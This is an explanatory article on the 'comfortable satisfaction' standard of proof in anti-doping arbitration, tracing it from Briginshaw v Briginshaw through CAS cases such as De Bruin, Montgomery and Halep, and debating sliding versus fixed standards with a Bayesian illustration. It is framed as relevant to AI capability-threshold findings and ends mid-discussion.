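# The comfortable satisfaction standard of proof in sports arbitration, and what it offers for findings about AI capability thresholds

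## What does "comfortable satisfaction" mean in a doping case?

Comfortable satisfaction is the standard of proof that sports tribunals use to decide whether someone has broken an anti-doping rule. It requires more than a belief that the accusation is probably true, which is enough in most civil cases, but less than the near-certainty needed for a criminal conviction. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets this standard in the World Anti-Doping Code, the common rulebook for drug testing and doping discipline in international sport.

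Doping tribunals work with imperfect evidence. A false finding may end the career of an innocent athlete, and a missed violation is unfair to honest competitors. People who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. If a law or treaty prohibits AI models beyond a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of ability, somebody has to settle beforehand how convinced they must be, and then decide from imperfect tests whether a particular model has crossed it. Sports tribunals have used the "comfortable satisfaction" standard for this purpose for more than twenty years.

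### Burden and standard

The burden of proof is the duty to prove a fact, and the party that bears it loses on that issue if its evidence is too weak. The standard of proof is how convinced the tribunal must be before it treats the fact as established.

Suppose a national agency accuses a runner of using EPO, a hormone that improves endurance by raising the number of red blood cells. The runner has never tested positive. A former training partner testifies that she saw him inject it, and the agency produces bank records showing that he paid a pharmacist who supplied EPO to other athletes. The runner says that the syringe held a permitted vitamin and that the payments were for more of it. The agency bears the burden of proof, so if the panel finds the two accounts equally believable, it must clear the runner whatever the standard of proof.

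Suppose instead that the panel leans towards the agency. On the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard, the agency wins if EPO is even slightly more likely than vitamins. Under the criminal standard, beyond reasonable doubt, it loses if the vitamin story remains a reasonable possibility, even an unlikely one. Comfortable satisfaction falls in between. If the witness and the bank records both hold up under questioning, the panel may well feel secure enough to find a violation, although it cannot rule out vitamins. Without the bank records, the agency has only a witness with a grudge, and a panel that still slightly prefers her account should probably acquit.

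WADA places comfortable satisfaction between the civil and criminal standards of proof but attaches no percentage to it. The Independent Tribunal's *Decision on Liability and Sanctions*, a 2023 ruling on the tennis player Simona Halep, puts the civil standard at "anything over 50%".

### From a charge to the Court of Arbitration for Sport

WADA adopted its first Code in Copenhagen in January 2003 and has reviewed it periodically since, according to its *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*. The edition now in force dates from 2021. WADA's board approved the next edition in December 2025, and Sport Integrity Australia tells its athletes that it applies from 1 January 2027.

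Organisations other than WADA prosecute most doping cases. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* uses the term "anti-doping organisation" for every body that adopts or enforces its rules, including international federations, national agencies, the organisers of major events, the Olympic and Paralympic committees, and WADA itself. Athletes, coaches and team doctors accept the rules as a condition of taking part in sport. WADA regards doping proceedings as distinct in nature from criminal and civil ones, and does not intend national criminal or civil legal standards to limit them. This allows the standard of proof in doping cases to differ from both the criminal and civil standards.

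Most final appeals in international cases go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne, an arbitration body that gets its authority from the agreement of sports organisations and athletes. According to its official profile, *The Court*, CAS dates from 1984, has more than 450 arbitrators and receives about 900 cases a year, ranging from employment disputes to contested elections. Each panel has one or three arbitrators.

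Halep's case went through every stage of the process. She is a Romanian tennis player who has twice ranked first in the world. The International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA), which handles doping control for the sport's international federation, brought the case. On 29 August 2022, after losing her first match at the US Open, she gave a urine sample, which officials split into an A and a B sample. A laboratory in Montreal found roxadustat in the A sample. Roxadustat is an anaemia drug that athletes may not use because it increases the production of red blood cells. On 7 October the ITIA notified Halep and provisionally suspended her, as the rules required. She asked for the B sample to be analysed, and it also contained the drug. The ITIA interviewed her and charged her on 31 October. She denied the charge in November, and the chair of the sport's independent panel then appointed a tribunal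 of three.

Halep, like other leading players, had an Athlete Biological Passport, a record of blood values from regular tests. Experts who reviewed hers thought it highly unlikely that the pattern had a normal physiological or medical cause. In May 2023, before the tribunal had held its hearing, the ITIA added a charge of blood doping. The tribunal heard both charges together in London over two days in June. In September it found against her on both and banned her for four years (ITIA, 2023).

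Both sides appealed. Halep wanted a ban no longer than the suspension she had already served, and the ITIA wanted four to six years. WADA provides for a fresh hearing when a doping case goes to CAS. The parties may bring evidence and arguments that the first tribunal never saw, and the earlier proceedings carry no weight. After three days of hearings with lay and expert witnesses, CAS (2024) cut the ban to nine months, a period that had ended before either side appealed.

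The athlete, the organisation that brought the case, the international federation, the athlete's national agency and WADA can all appeal. In July 2025 CAS (2025) upheld an appeal by the ITIA against the British player Tara Moore and imposed a four-year ban. Cases below international level may go to a national appeal body first.

### Article 3.1, phrase by phrase

The standard comes from Article 3.1 of the Code, which signatories (the organisations that have accepted the Code) must include in their own rules without substantive change. The Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 3*, the New Zealand version for 2027, replaces "the Anti-Doping Organization" with "the Commission" and changes little else. The same standard should therefore apply to an athlete in Auckland, London or Lausanne.

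Article 3.1 puts the burden of proof on the anti-doping organisation, which must establish that a violation occurred. So in setting out the law on Halep's blood-doping charge, the Independent Tribunal said that if the ITIA failed to prove its case to the required standard, the player "must be acquitted".

The organisation must establish the violation "to the comfortable satisfaction of the hearing panel". The standard concerns the state of mind of the people deciding the case, so it doesn't help the organisation that its investigators, or WADA's scientists, are entirely convinced. On appeal, the CAS arbitrators must be satisfied themselves, and they can reach a different result under the same rule. In 2023 the first tribunal said it was comfortably satisfied on the blood-doping charge against Halep, but in 2024 the CAS panel was "not comfortably satisfied" and dismissed the charge.

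The two panels did not weigh the same material, though. The first tribunal thought it wrong to consider a private blood test that Halep had on 9 September 2022, before surgery, but CAS took it into account. CAS also noted her public statements that she would not compete again that year. Both facts affected the plausibility of the doping schemes the first tribunal had relied on. The reversal therefore does not show how much two panels would disagree about identical evidence. Such disagreement would be more worrying, because the standard rests on the panel's own conviction.

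The panel must reach its view "bearing in mind the seriousness of the allegation which is made". The idea goes back to *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, a 1938 Australian divorce case, and is usually read to mean that a more serious charge requires stronger evidence but does not change the standard of proof.

WADA then sets a lower and an upper limit: the standard is "in all cases" greater than a "mere balance of probability" and less than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The words "in all cases" limit how far a panel can adjust the standard to the seriousness of the charge. It can't require the organisation to meet the criminal standard for even the gravest accusation, or accept a bare probability for even the most minor. Because of the upper limit, a panel may find that an athlete doped while accepting that a reasonable doubt remains, and the athlete may lose four years of a short career as a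 result.

In an official comment on the article, WADA justifies the level by saying that the standard is comparable to the one applied "in most countries to cases involving professional misconduct". The comparison fits an athlete's position fairly well, since a doctor or lawyer before a disciplinary body faces the loss of a livelihood but not prison. The legal claim is harder to assess because the comment names no country and cites no authority.

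CAS panels also commonly apply comfortable satisfaction in match-fixing cases, although the Code does not govern those cases and a sport's own rules may set a different standard.

### Who must prove what

The last sentence of Article 3.1 covers what the athlete has to prove. Once the organisation has proved a violation, much of the argument is usually about the length of the ban, and the Code often puts the burden of proof on the athlete for that question. Halep admitted that roxadustat was in her sample. To avoid the standard four-year ban, she had to prove only on the balance of probabilities that she had not taken it intentionally. The first tribunal rejected her explanation that it came from a contaminated supplement. CAS accepted the explanation as more likely than not, and also found that she bore no significant fault.

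| Fact in dispute | Who must prove it | How convinced the panel must be |
|---|---|---|
| A violation occurred | The organisation | Comfortably satisfied |
| The athlete did not intend the violation (for a drug such as roxadustat) | The athlete | More likely than not |
| The laboratory departed from the required procedure | The athlete | More likely than not |
| That departure could reasonably have caused the positive result | The athlete | A reasonable possibility is enough |
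| The departure did not in fact cause the result | The organisation, once the athlete has proved the two preceding points | Comfortably satisfied |

The row on intention does not hold for every drug. The Code classes some substances, such as the stimulants in certain cold medicines, as "specified". Athletes are more likely to have taken these for some reason other than performance, so the ban starts at two years and the organisation must prove intention if it wants four. Another exception, in Article 10.2.1.3, works against the athlete, who may have to disprove intention to the panel's comfortable satisfaction if they cannot explain where a drug came from.

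A still weaker test applies before the main hearing. An athlete can get a mandatory provisional suspension lifted by showing that the case is "likely" to end in, for example, a finding of no violation. WADA defines "likely" here as somewhat less than the balance of probability, and so lower than the ordinary meaning of more than 50%, but well above a mere possibility. It also asks for concrete evidence.

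### Presence and use

The Code lists eleven kinds of violation, and how much the standard of proof matters in practice depends a good deal on which one the organisation alleges. The simplest is the presence of a prohibited substance in the athlete's sample, under Article 2.1. WADA has specified in advance what counts as sufficient proof. For instance, it is enough that the laboratory finds the substance in the A sample and the athlete waives analysis of the B sample, or that the B sample confirms the A. For most substances any quantity is enough, but some have a decision limit, a measured value above which a laboratory reports a positive result. The organisation does not have to prove intention, carelessness or even knowledge, which affect only the consequences. The Code also contains presumptions that accredited laboratories followed their procedures and that approved test methods are scientifically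 valid.

Because so much is settled beforehand, the panel seldom has to deliberate over whether a presence violation occurred. Halep did not dispute hers by the time of her hearing, and the Independent Tribunal remarked that her acceptance necessarily meant it could be comfortably satisfied of the violation. The parties instead disputed how the drug had entered her body.

In a charge of use, under Article 2.2, the organisation alleges that the athlete took a prohibited substance or used a prohibited method, such as a blood transfusion. A positive sample can support this charge as well as a charge of presence, and the ITIA brought both over Halep's roxadustat. But the organisation can also prove use without a positive sample, because Article 3.2 allows proof by "any reliable means". WADA gives as examples admissions, credible witnesses, documents, and conclusions from a series of blood or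 urine samples. It rules out lie-detector results. Even an A sample that no B sample has confirmed may serve as proof, if the data are reliable and the organisation can explain satisfactorily why the confirmation is missing. As with presence, the athlete's intention is irrelevant, unless the charge is attempted use.

The organisation need not name the drug. The ITIA did not name one when it charged Halep with blood doping based on her biological passport. WADA treats matching A and B samples as sufficient by definition, but it has no equivalent for this kind of evidence. The panel has to weigh all the evidence, including the athlete's innocent explanations, and decide whether it is comfortably satisfied.

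The Athletics Integrity Unit's *WA v Gemechu* (2024) concerns the distance runner Tsehay Gemechu. The charge rested on three blood samples that pointed to manipulation, one from March 2020 and two from the spring of 2022. Gemechu denied any involvement in doping, but the panel found that she had committed a use violation and banned her for four years.

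## Where did the standard come from?

The phrase "comfortable satisfaction" comes from an Australian divorce case. Frederick Briginshaw asked the Supreme Court of Victoria for a divorce, alleging that his wife, Clarice, had committed adultery. The state's Marriage Act 1928 required the court to "satisfy itself, so far as it reasonably can" that the allegation was true, but did not specify how convinced the court had to be.

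The couple had separated in 1935. In 1937 Mrs Briginshaw moved to Devonport in Tasmania, where she lived under her maiden name. On 19 June she met a bank clerk at a dance. Both said that he drove her home, they talked in the car for about twenty minutes and he kissed her twice. The husband had no eyewitness to anything more, so his case rested on alleged confessions. A woman who had volunteered to gather evidence for the husband said that the clerk had admitted to having sex with Mrs Briginshaw, and an inquiry agent said that the clerk had later effectively confirmed it. The clerk denied both admissions.

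The trial judge thought all the witnesses gave their evidence well, said he did not know what to believe, and dismissed the petition. He added that in an ordinary civil case he might well have thought the probabilities favoured the husband, but he was not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt. The husband appealed, arguing that the judge had wrongly applied the criminal standard.

In *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938), the High Court of Australia agreed that the criminal standard of proof did not apply to adultery in a divorce. The husband, who had alleged the adultery, still lost by four judges to one. Most of the majority thought the trial judge had never really believed the adultery had happened, and none of them was willing to find it proved from a printed record. Chief Justice Latham dissented and would have ordered a new trial.

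### "Inexact proofs"

Justice Dixon's judgment became the most influential. He held that a court cannot find a fact by "a mere mechanical comparison of probabilities", because it must actually believe the fact. The proof needed for that belief depends on how serious the allegation is, how unlikely such an event is, and how grave the consequences are. In a grave matter, Dixon wrote, "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences" should not be enough. He gave the example of a court deciding on which of two dates an admitted event took place, which may properly rely on material that no prudent person would accept as proof of serious wrongdoing.

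Dixon wrote of "reasonable satisfaction". Justice Rich supplied the more famous phrase when he wrote that a charge like adultery calls for careful weighing of testimony and "a comfortable satisfaction that the tribunal has reached both a correct and just conclusion". He added that this did not require the certainty of a criminal trial.

Neither judge proposed a standard of proof between the civil and the criminal. Dixon rejected the idea outright. He said that the common law had "fortunately" never developed a third standard, and that judges who said fraud must be "clearly" proved were not creating one. Among their colleagues, Latham applied the ordinary civil standard with a warning to be careful, McTiernan wrote of a standard proportionate to the gravity of the issue, and Starke thought that a serious allegation remains unproved if there is still a reasonable doubt. *Briginshaw* therefore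 offers some support for an intermediate standard, but not from the two judges whose language sports law borrowed.

The decision soon conflicted with English law, because England's Court of Appeal held that a spouse alleging adultery must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. In a 1948 appeal to the High Court of Australia, counsel asked the judges to reconsider *Briginshaw* for the sake of uniformity, but the court kept to it. In *Watts v Watts* (1953), the court followed *Briginshaw* and overruled two state decisions, but allowed for a stricter rule in special cases, such as when a finding of adultery would make a child illegitimate. In *Mann v. Mann* (1957), it added that the *Briginshaw* standard would apply until the House of Lords clearly overruled it.

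Australian judges later settled on Dixon's reading. In *Neat Holdings v Karajan Holdings* (1992), the High Court said that the balance of probabilities governs civil cases even when one side alleges fraud or a crime. Proving such an allegation can take stronger evidence, however, because people do not ordinarily behave fraudulently or criminally. Section 140 of Australia's Evidence Act 1995 put this position into statute. It requires civil courts to decide on the balance of probabilities and to take into account, among other things, the gravity of the matters alleged. Later cases collected in vLex's *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* treat the section as reflecting the 1938 principles.

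Australian civil courts still apply the balance of probabilities when they speak of comfortable satisfaction, whereas a doping panel using the same words under the Code is applying a higher standard.

### How the phrase reached sport

The change happened at CAS in the 1990s. The earliest award to which panels of that decade trace the phrase came from the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, where two Russians appealed against their disqualification for doping. Doping.nl's *CAS OG_1996_03 Andrei Korneev vs IOC* identifies them as the swimmer Andrei Korneev and the wrestler Zakhar Gouliev.

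Two years later, a Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) panel heard *N., J., Y., W. / Fédération Internationale de Natation (FINA)* (1998), a case about four young Chinese swimmers who had tested positive for triamterene, a prohibited diuretic. As quoted in the award, the rules of FINA, swimming's international federation, did not specify a standard of proof, so the panel had to supply one. It called the standard high, "less than criminal standard, but more than the ordinary civil standard", and adopted the 1996 test, which it quoted as "comfortable satisfaction of the Court having in mind the seriousness of the allegation".

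By December 1998, the phrase meant the intermediate standard that Dixon had rejected. The panel reasoned that applying a criminal standard to a disciplinary charge confuses the public law of the state with the private law of an association. This explains why a federation need not meet the criminal standard, but not why it should have to prove more than an ordinary civil claimant does. The panel seems to have based that higher requirement on the reference to seriousness, which in Australia had never raised the standard.

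The awards don't establish whether Australian arbitrators brought the phrase to CAS. Rich's wording is distinctive, and CAS had Australian arbitrators in the 1990s. But the arbitrators in the Chinese swimmers' case came from England, China and Switzerland, and they cited the 1996 award for the test, not *Briginshaw*. An Australian may have introduced the phrase in Atlanta or earlier, but so may anyone else who had read *Briginshaw*.

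### De Bruin

Michelle Smith de Bruin, an Irish swimmer, had won several gold medals at the Atlanta Olympics. Early on 10 January 1998, a married couple who collected samples for FINA arrived unannounced at her home. She went back into the house, out of their sight, for four to six minutes by their estimate or one to two by hers. When she later gave a urine sample, a baggy fleece blocked the female officer's view. As the couple drove away, they realised they had both smelled spirits. The laboratory reported a strong odour of whisky and a concentration of alcohol "in no way compatible with human consumption". It also found signs that she had taken a substance from which the body makes testosterone.

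FINA charged her with manipulating the sample, not with the presence of a drug, and banned her for four years. She appealed, and in May 1999 CAS heard the case in public, which it had never done before, according to The Irish Times' *The CAS Statement*.

Her lawyers argued that the sample might not be hers and that, if it was, somebody else might have tampered with it. They said FINA had to rule out every possibility except manipulation by the swimmer herself. The Independent's *Drugs In Sport* reported that her lawyer told the panel there was "a reasonable possibility" of another culprit. That would be a good defence in a criminal court. FINA's lawyer was willing to argue by the criminal standard too, and said that the federation had proved its case beyond reasonable doubt.

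In *B. / Fédération Internationale de Natation (FINA)* (1999), a Court of Arbitration for Sport panel repeated the intermediate standard from the previous December almost word for word. Two of its three arbitrators had also sat in the earlier case. The panel accepted that an accusation of manipulation was extremely serious because it attributes dishonesty to the athlete. But FINA only had to make the panel "comfortably satisfied" that she was the culprit, without excluding every other explanation.

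Nobody had seen De Bruin tamper with the sample, so the evidence was circumstantial. She had had an opportunity, and the testosterone finding supplied a motive. A forensic institute in Lausanne found no sign that anyone had opened and reclosed the sealed container for her B sample, and within the limits of its experiments it could not open such a container without leaving marks. To tamper with the sample, a third party would have needed to know about an unannounced test, find an anonymous sample, get access to it and open the container undetected. The panel thought this was the kind of possibility that criminal courts dismiss as unreasonable doubt. It dismissed the appeal, and said that FINA would have succeeded even if De Bruin had been right about what FINA had to prove. *De Bruin* is therefore good authority for the standard's wording but a poor illustration of its effect, because by the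 panel's own account the result would have been the same under a stricter test.

### Competing rules and the first Code

Other sports required stronger proof. In athletics, Rule 59.6 of the International Association of Athletics Federations (IAAF), the sport's world governing body, required national federations to prove doping offences beyond reasonable doubt. This standard could decide a case, as the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *IAAF v. USATF & Y* (2004) shows. An American athlete tested positive for traces of the steroid nandrolone, and a hearing panel found a violation in March 2000. In July an appeals board cleared the athlete because a negative result from a sample taken six days after the positive one raised "a reasonable doubt".

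Sports differed on many things besides the standard of proof. In *The Doping Cases and the Need for the International Court of Arbitration* (1999), Kavanagh, an Australian judge and CAS arbitrator, described inconsistent procedures and penalties, and national courts that applied their own principles. Kavanagh gave the example of the American runner Butch Reynolds, whose dispute went through four tribunal hearings and five court hearings in three and a half years. At one point, American arbitrators had lifted his ban while the IAAF was ordering the national federation to enforce it.

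Meanwhile, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) was extending its own standard beyond swimming. In *M. / International Olympic Committee (IOC)* (2003), a case about a cross-country skier, a panel applied comfortable satisfaction to whether a laboratory had properly carried out its test for Aranesp, a drug that acts like EPO.

When WADA adopted the first Code in 2003, Article 3.1 used nearly the same words as the 1996 award and added the upper and lower limits that CAS had drawn in the swimming cases. The IAAF aligned its rules with the Code on 1 March 2004, giving up the criminal standard. By the Athens Olympics that August, every summer Olympic sport had accepted the Code, although *Circumstantial Evidence Cases in Sports* (2006) notes that cycling did so only just before the Games.

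### Montgomery and Gaines

The change in athletics led to a dispute almost at once. In September 2003 federal agents searched the Bay Area Laboratory Cooperative (BALCO), a Californian company that supplied athletes with drugs that were hard or impossible to detect. Its best-known product was "the Clear", a designer steroid that routine tests could not identify until a coach sent a sample to the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) in 2003. In June 2004 USADA charged the sprinter Tim Montgomery, a former world record holder, with using BALCO's drugs. It brought a similar case against another sprinter, Chryste Gaines. Neither case involved a positive test. USADA first asked for lifetime bans and later for four-year bans.

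The same three arbitrators heard both cases, chaired by Yves Fortier, who had also presided in *De Bruin*. The parties disagreed about the standard of proof because the rules had changed between the alleged doping and the charges. USADA alleged that Montgomery had begun doping in February 2000 and Gaines in September 2000. At both times, Rule 59.6 still required proof beyond reasonable doubt. The athletes argued that this rule should apply because the US Supreme Court treats the burden of proof as a matter of substance, which a later rule cannot change retroactively.

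USADA replied that the standard was a matter of procedure. The new IAAF rules did not apply to cases pending on 1 March 2004, so USADA inferred that they could apply to charges brought afterwards. It also cited CAS decisions rejecting the criminal standard in doping cases.

The panel did not choose between the two standards. In a March 2005 ruling, which the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *USADA vs Tim Montgomery* (2005) reproduces, it said that this debate "looms larger in theory than practice". It reasoned that a more serious allegation is generally less likely to be true, so stronger evidence is needed to show that it is probably true. A finding of doping could destroy an athlete's reputation and career, which might matter to the athlete as much as liberty. USADA would therefore need an extremely high level of proof even under the lower standard, and lawyers on both sides accepted this.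 The panel concluded that the choice of standard would make "little, if indeed any, difference".

In 1999 Fortier's panel had described comfortable satisfaction as more than the civil standard. In 2005 he and his colleagues explained it as the civil standard applied flexibly, which is closer to Dixon than to *De Bruin*. They thought Article 3.1 provided for the same approach, though they did not decide the point. That reading is hard to reconcile with the article's lower limit.

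USADA presented seven types of evidence against Montgomery, including documents seized from BALCO, statements by its president, Victor Conte, unusual blood results, a table of steroid levels from 56 urine tests and newspaper reports of secret grand jury testimony. The panel relied on only one, the testimony of the sprinter Kelli White, who had admitted her own doping and accepted a two-year ban. She said that at a meeting in Portugal in March 2001 Montgomery had asked her, "Does it make your calves tight?" When she said yes, he phoned someone, probably Conte, and passed on her answer. White had no doubt that "it" was the Clear.

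White was also the decisive witness in *USADA vs Chryste Gaines* at the Court of Arbitration for Sport. The two women had trained together and often joked about Conte and his products. White testified that Gaines called her after appearing before the grand jury in the BALCO investigation, and said she had been asked about using "it" and had answered that she did but stopped because it made her gain weight. Again White said that "it" meant the Clear. Gaines's own lawyer told the panel that the conversation would be an admission if the panel believed White about both what was said and what "it" meant.

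Neither athlete testified. The panel ruled that it could hold Montgomery's silence against him and gave him a chance to reconsider. Gaines's lawyer had already declined an offer to warn her if the evidence looked bad. The panel drew no inference from either athlete's silence, because it found White entirely credible and nobody had contradicted her. It said it had "no doubt" and was "more than comfortably satisfied". It banned both sprinters for two years and cancelled their results from the time of the admissions. Montgomery lost all his results after March 2001, including his world record.

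The panel had no doubt, so it was right that the standard made no difference to these two athletes, but that claim is less secure as a general rule. USADA's own lawyer conceded that it would have been "a real different issue" if Montgomery had testified that "it" meant something else. If he had named a legal supplement, a panel might still have believed White and felt comfortably satisfied, while accepting that a short conversation more than four years earlier left room for reasonable doubt. The old IAAF rule would then have cleared him. Dixon had expected such cases to be very rare, because a court that has examined the evidence critically and formed a definite opinion seldom retains a reasonable doubt about it, but he insisted that the standards did differ.

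## How does a more serious allegation change what must be proved?

Article 3.1 of the Code requires a panel to bear in mind the seriousness of the allegation, but WADA doesn't explain what difference seriousness should make. On one reading, the standard of proof rises with the seriousness of the charge, so the panel must be more convinced. On the other, the standard stays fixed, but a more serious charge takes more cogent evidence to meet it.

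Suppose one witness says that a skier took a banned stimulant before a race, and an equally credible witness says that a team doctor spent years giving blood transfusions to a whole national squad. A panel with a sliding standard might want to be 65% sure of the first story and 85% sure of the second. A panel with a fixed standard might want to be 75% sure of both. It would still need more evidence against the doctor, because a secret programme lasting years is a more surprising thing to hear about than one athlete taking one pill. (The percentages are only illustrations.)

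So the doctor's guilt is harder to prove on either reading. The readings differ when a serious allegation isn't surprising. If other evidence has shown that the squad was doping on a large scale, the panel with the fixed standard has little reason left to be sceptical, but the panel with the sliding standard must still be 85% sure.

### CAS panels have said both

The fixed reading has the better-argued support at CAS. In *Belov* (2018), a Russian cross-country skier's appeal over the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the panel held that the standard stays the same and that more serious allegations need more cogent evidence to meet it.

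The panel in *Cesare*, a match-fixing case against UEFA, European football's governing body, took the same view. According to a summary by Football Legal, the panel denied that there was a sliding scale within comfortable satisfaction, but said that serious allegations call for "a high degree of confidence in the quality of the evidence". Evidence quality was a problem in that case because neither side called witnesses, so the arbitrators could not question anyone with direct knowledge of the plot. They could use transcripts, court decisions and written statements, but found themselves "assessing previous assessments".

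The fullest explanation is in *Lipkin* (2022), in which WADA challenged a federation's decision not to pursue a Russian canoeist. CAS held that a more serious allegation requires more cogent evidence but, "contrary to what is often asserted", does not change the standard itself. It gave two reasons for wanting stronger evidence: grave wrongdoing is less likely to have happened in the first place, and a finding of it has heavier consequences.

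CAS arbitrators were among those who had asserted the contrary. In the appeal of the biathlete Yana Romanova, another Sochi case, CAS described comfortable satisfaction as "a kind of sliding scale", on which a more serious allegation with more serious consequences requires "higher certainty". CAS used the same words in the appeal of her teammate Olga Zaytseva. CAS had put both appeals on hold until it issued its reasons in *Belov* and seven related cases, so the arbitrators presumably knew of the fixed reading when they wrote these decisions.

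Belov and Romanova both won, so the choice of wording probably didn't decide either case. But the evidence differed between the athletes, and two results are too few to be sure.

The confusion has spread beyond CAS. In 2023 a cricket agent, Moghees Ahmed, allegedly offered a county head coach a share of his commission if the coach picked Ahmed's players for franchise tournaments. In its *Decision on Liability* (2025), the England and Wales Cricket Board (ECB) Anti-Corruption Tribunal began its account of the law with two points from CAS awards. The first was that more serious allegations need more cogent evidence, and the second, citing *Cesare*, was that the tribunal needs a high degree of confidence in the quality of the evidence. The tribunal then said "It follows from the above" that the standard is a sliding scale, and quoted a CAS award from athletics to that effect. That conclusion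 doesn't follow from the two points, and the *Cesare* panel had expressly denied that the standard is a sliding scale.

Ahmed would probably have lost on either reading. The tribunal found the coach clear and consistent, noted that he had reported the conversation promptly, and saw no reason for him to invent it, while it called Ahmed evasive. A footnote in the ECB's *Moghees Ahmed v Cricket Regulator Appeal Decision* (2025) refers to the tribunal's passage for the standard of proof.

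CAS panels do not have to follow each other's awards, and no higher body has chosen between the readings. *Lipkin* deserves more weight than the sliding-scale awards because its panel addressed the opposing view and gave reasons. But legal advice that CAS applies a fixed standard would be incomplete without mentioning *Romanova*.

### Cricket's codes

Article 3.1 of the anti-corruption code of the International Cricket Council (ICC), cricket's world governing body, closely follows WADA's wording, including the lower and upper limits. The current text doesn't support the code's reputation for setting a sliding scale. According to the ICC's web page *The Code & PMOA*, this edition took effect on 1 June 2024, and the previous code still covers offences committed before then. This makes no difference to the standard of proof, because the 2021 edition used the same formula.

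Indian cricket has an explicit sliding scale. The Board of Control for Cricket in India (BCCI) has a separate code on racism, and its *Article 6 Standard of Proof and Evidence* also uses the test of whether the commissioner hearing the case is "comfortably satisfied". But here the phrase covers a range from "a mere balance of probability" for the least serious offences to proof beyond reasonable doubt for the most serious. WADA's limits rule out both ends of that range.

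The Indian rule at least states openly that more serious offences require stronger proof. But Article 6.1 specifies only the two ends of the scale, so the commissioner has to decide where each offence belongs. The rule also makes the worst racist abuse the hardest to prove, even when the accusation is not improbable.

### Two courts that refused to slide

National courts have had much the same argument about the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities. In *Re H* (1996), an English case about child abuse, Lord Nicholls said that the more serious an allegation, the less likely it is to be true, and the stronger the evidence for it should be. He was describing how to apply the ordinary standard, but some lawyers and judges came to speak of a "heightened" civil standard for serious cases.

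The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected that idea in *Re B* (2008). A teenager had accused her stepfather of sexual abuse, and the courts had to decide whether two younger children were at risk. The trial judge couldn't say whether the abuse had happened. Lord Hoffmann held that English law has only one civil standard, the balance of probabilities. Baroness Hale agreed that the standard should not change with the seriousness of the allegation or the seriousness of the consequences.

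Hale also wrote that there is "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability". Murder is rare, but drug abuse is also serious and is all too common. She borrowed an example that Hoffmann had used in an earlier case. An animal that a witness sees in Regent's Park in London is more likely to be a dog than a lion, unless the witness saw it next to the open door of the lions' enclosure at the zoo.

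Later that year the Supreme Court of Canada reached the same result in *F.H. v. McDougall*. A former pupil of a residential school in British Columbia had sued a supervisor over sexual assaults in the 1960s. The trial judge believed him, but an appeal court reversed the decision, partly because it thought such a serious allegation called for closer scrutiny of the inconsistencies in his evidence. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's finding. It held that the same standard of proof applies in every civil case, and that judges should examine evidence carefully whether or not the allegation is serious. The court accepted that inherent improbability can matter, but declined to make a rule about when or how much.

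Neither decision binds CAS, and Article 3.1 expressly sets a higher standard than the one they concern. But they reveal a weakness in *Lipkin*. The CAS panel treated seriousness as a general reason to think an allegation unlikely, whereas the British and Canadian judges would ask whether the particular allegation is unlikely in the circumstances.

### If serious wrongdoing is less likely

A panel has some idea of how likely a violation is before it considers the evidence in dispute. Statisticians call this the prior probability. The strength of the evidence can be expressed as a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence would be if the athlete had committed the violation than if the athlete had not. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities, combines the two:

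**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The posterior odds are the odds of a violation once the panel has taken the evidence into account.

Suppose comfortable satisfaction meant a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the prior probability is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 36 (36 × 1/9 = 4). If the prior is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, it needs a ratio of 396. The panel ends up equally convinced in both cases, but the less likely allegation needs evidence eleven times as strong. Evidence with a ratio of 36 would raise a prior of 1% to only about 27%.

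So an improbable allegation can require more cogent evidence without changing the standard of proof, as the *Lipkin* panel said. But the calculation doesn't show that serious allegations are improbable, and in doping cases it is often doubtful that they are.

*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), by Rolf Ulrich and colleagues, estimated that about 44% of athletes at the 2011 World Championships and 57% at that year's Pan-Arab Games had doped in the previous year. Athletes answered on tablets, and the researchers could estimate the overall rate without knowing whether any individual was answering the doping question or a harmless one. The estimates are rough because athletes who misunderstood the instructions or hurried through them could have distorted the figures.

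If the 44% figure were right and a panel used it as its prior, evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5 would raise the probability of doping to 80%. A panel that assumed a prior of 1%, because doping is serious and serious wrongdoing is rare, would require a likelihood ratio nearly eighty times as high, and would therefore clear many athletes who had probably doped.

However, a survey of a whole championship is a poor guide to whether one competitor doped. Doping rates vary between events, countries and periods, so a panel's prior can differ greatly depending on which group it compares the athlete with. A high prior also disadvantages a clean athlete in a dirty sport, who needs more favourable evidence because other people doped. The panel must avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the organisation singled out a runner because of her blood values, those values belong in the likelihood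 ratio and can't also raise the prior.

Some grave charges are logically less likely because they have more parts, not because they are more serious. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) accused Romanova of taking part in a conspiracy, and CAS required proof that she knew about it and had personally committed a specific violation. An athlete who doped and knowingly joined a conspiracy has necessarily doped, so the fuller accusation can't be more probable than the simpler one.

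The likelihood ratio also helps in weighing missing evidence. Ahmed complained that the case against him rested on one man's word. The ECB Anti-Corruption Tribunal replied that people who make corrupt approaches usually try not to leave a record. If there would probably be no record whether or not the approach took place, the lack of one has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds in either direction, so the case still depended almost entirely on the coach's word.

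The Romanova panel made a similar allowance for the IOC, which can't compel people to testify or hand over documents. Arbitrators should be realistic about what evidence such a body can obtain. This allowance is sensible as long as they use it to interpret gaps in the evidence, but if they accept a weaker case because a stronger one was hard to build, they have lowered the standard of proof.

### If a mistake would cost more

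The other reason in *Lipkin* is that a long ban does an innocent athlete more harm than a short one, so the panel should be more careful before making a finding that could lead to a long ban. This reason doesn't depend on how likely the violation is. John Kaplan, an American law professor, worked out the implications of this kind of reasoning in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968).

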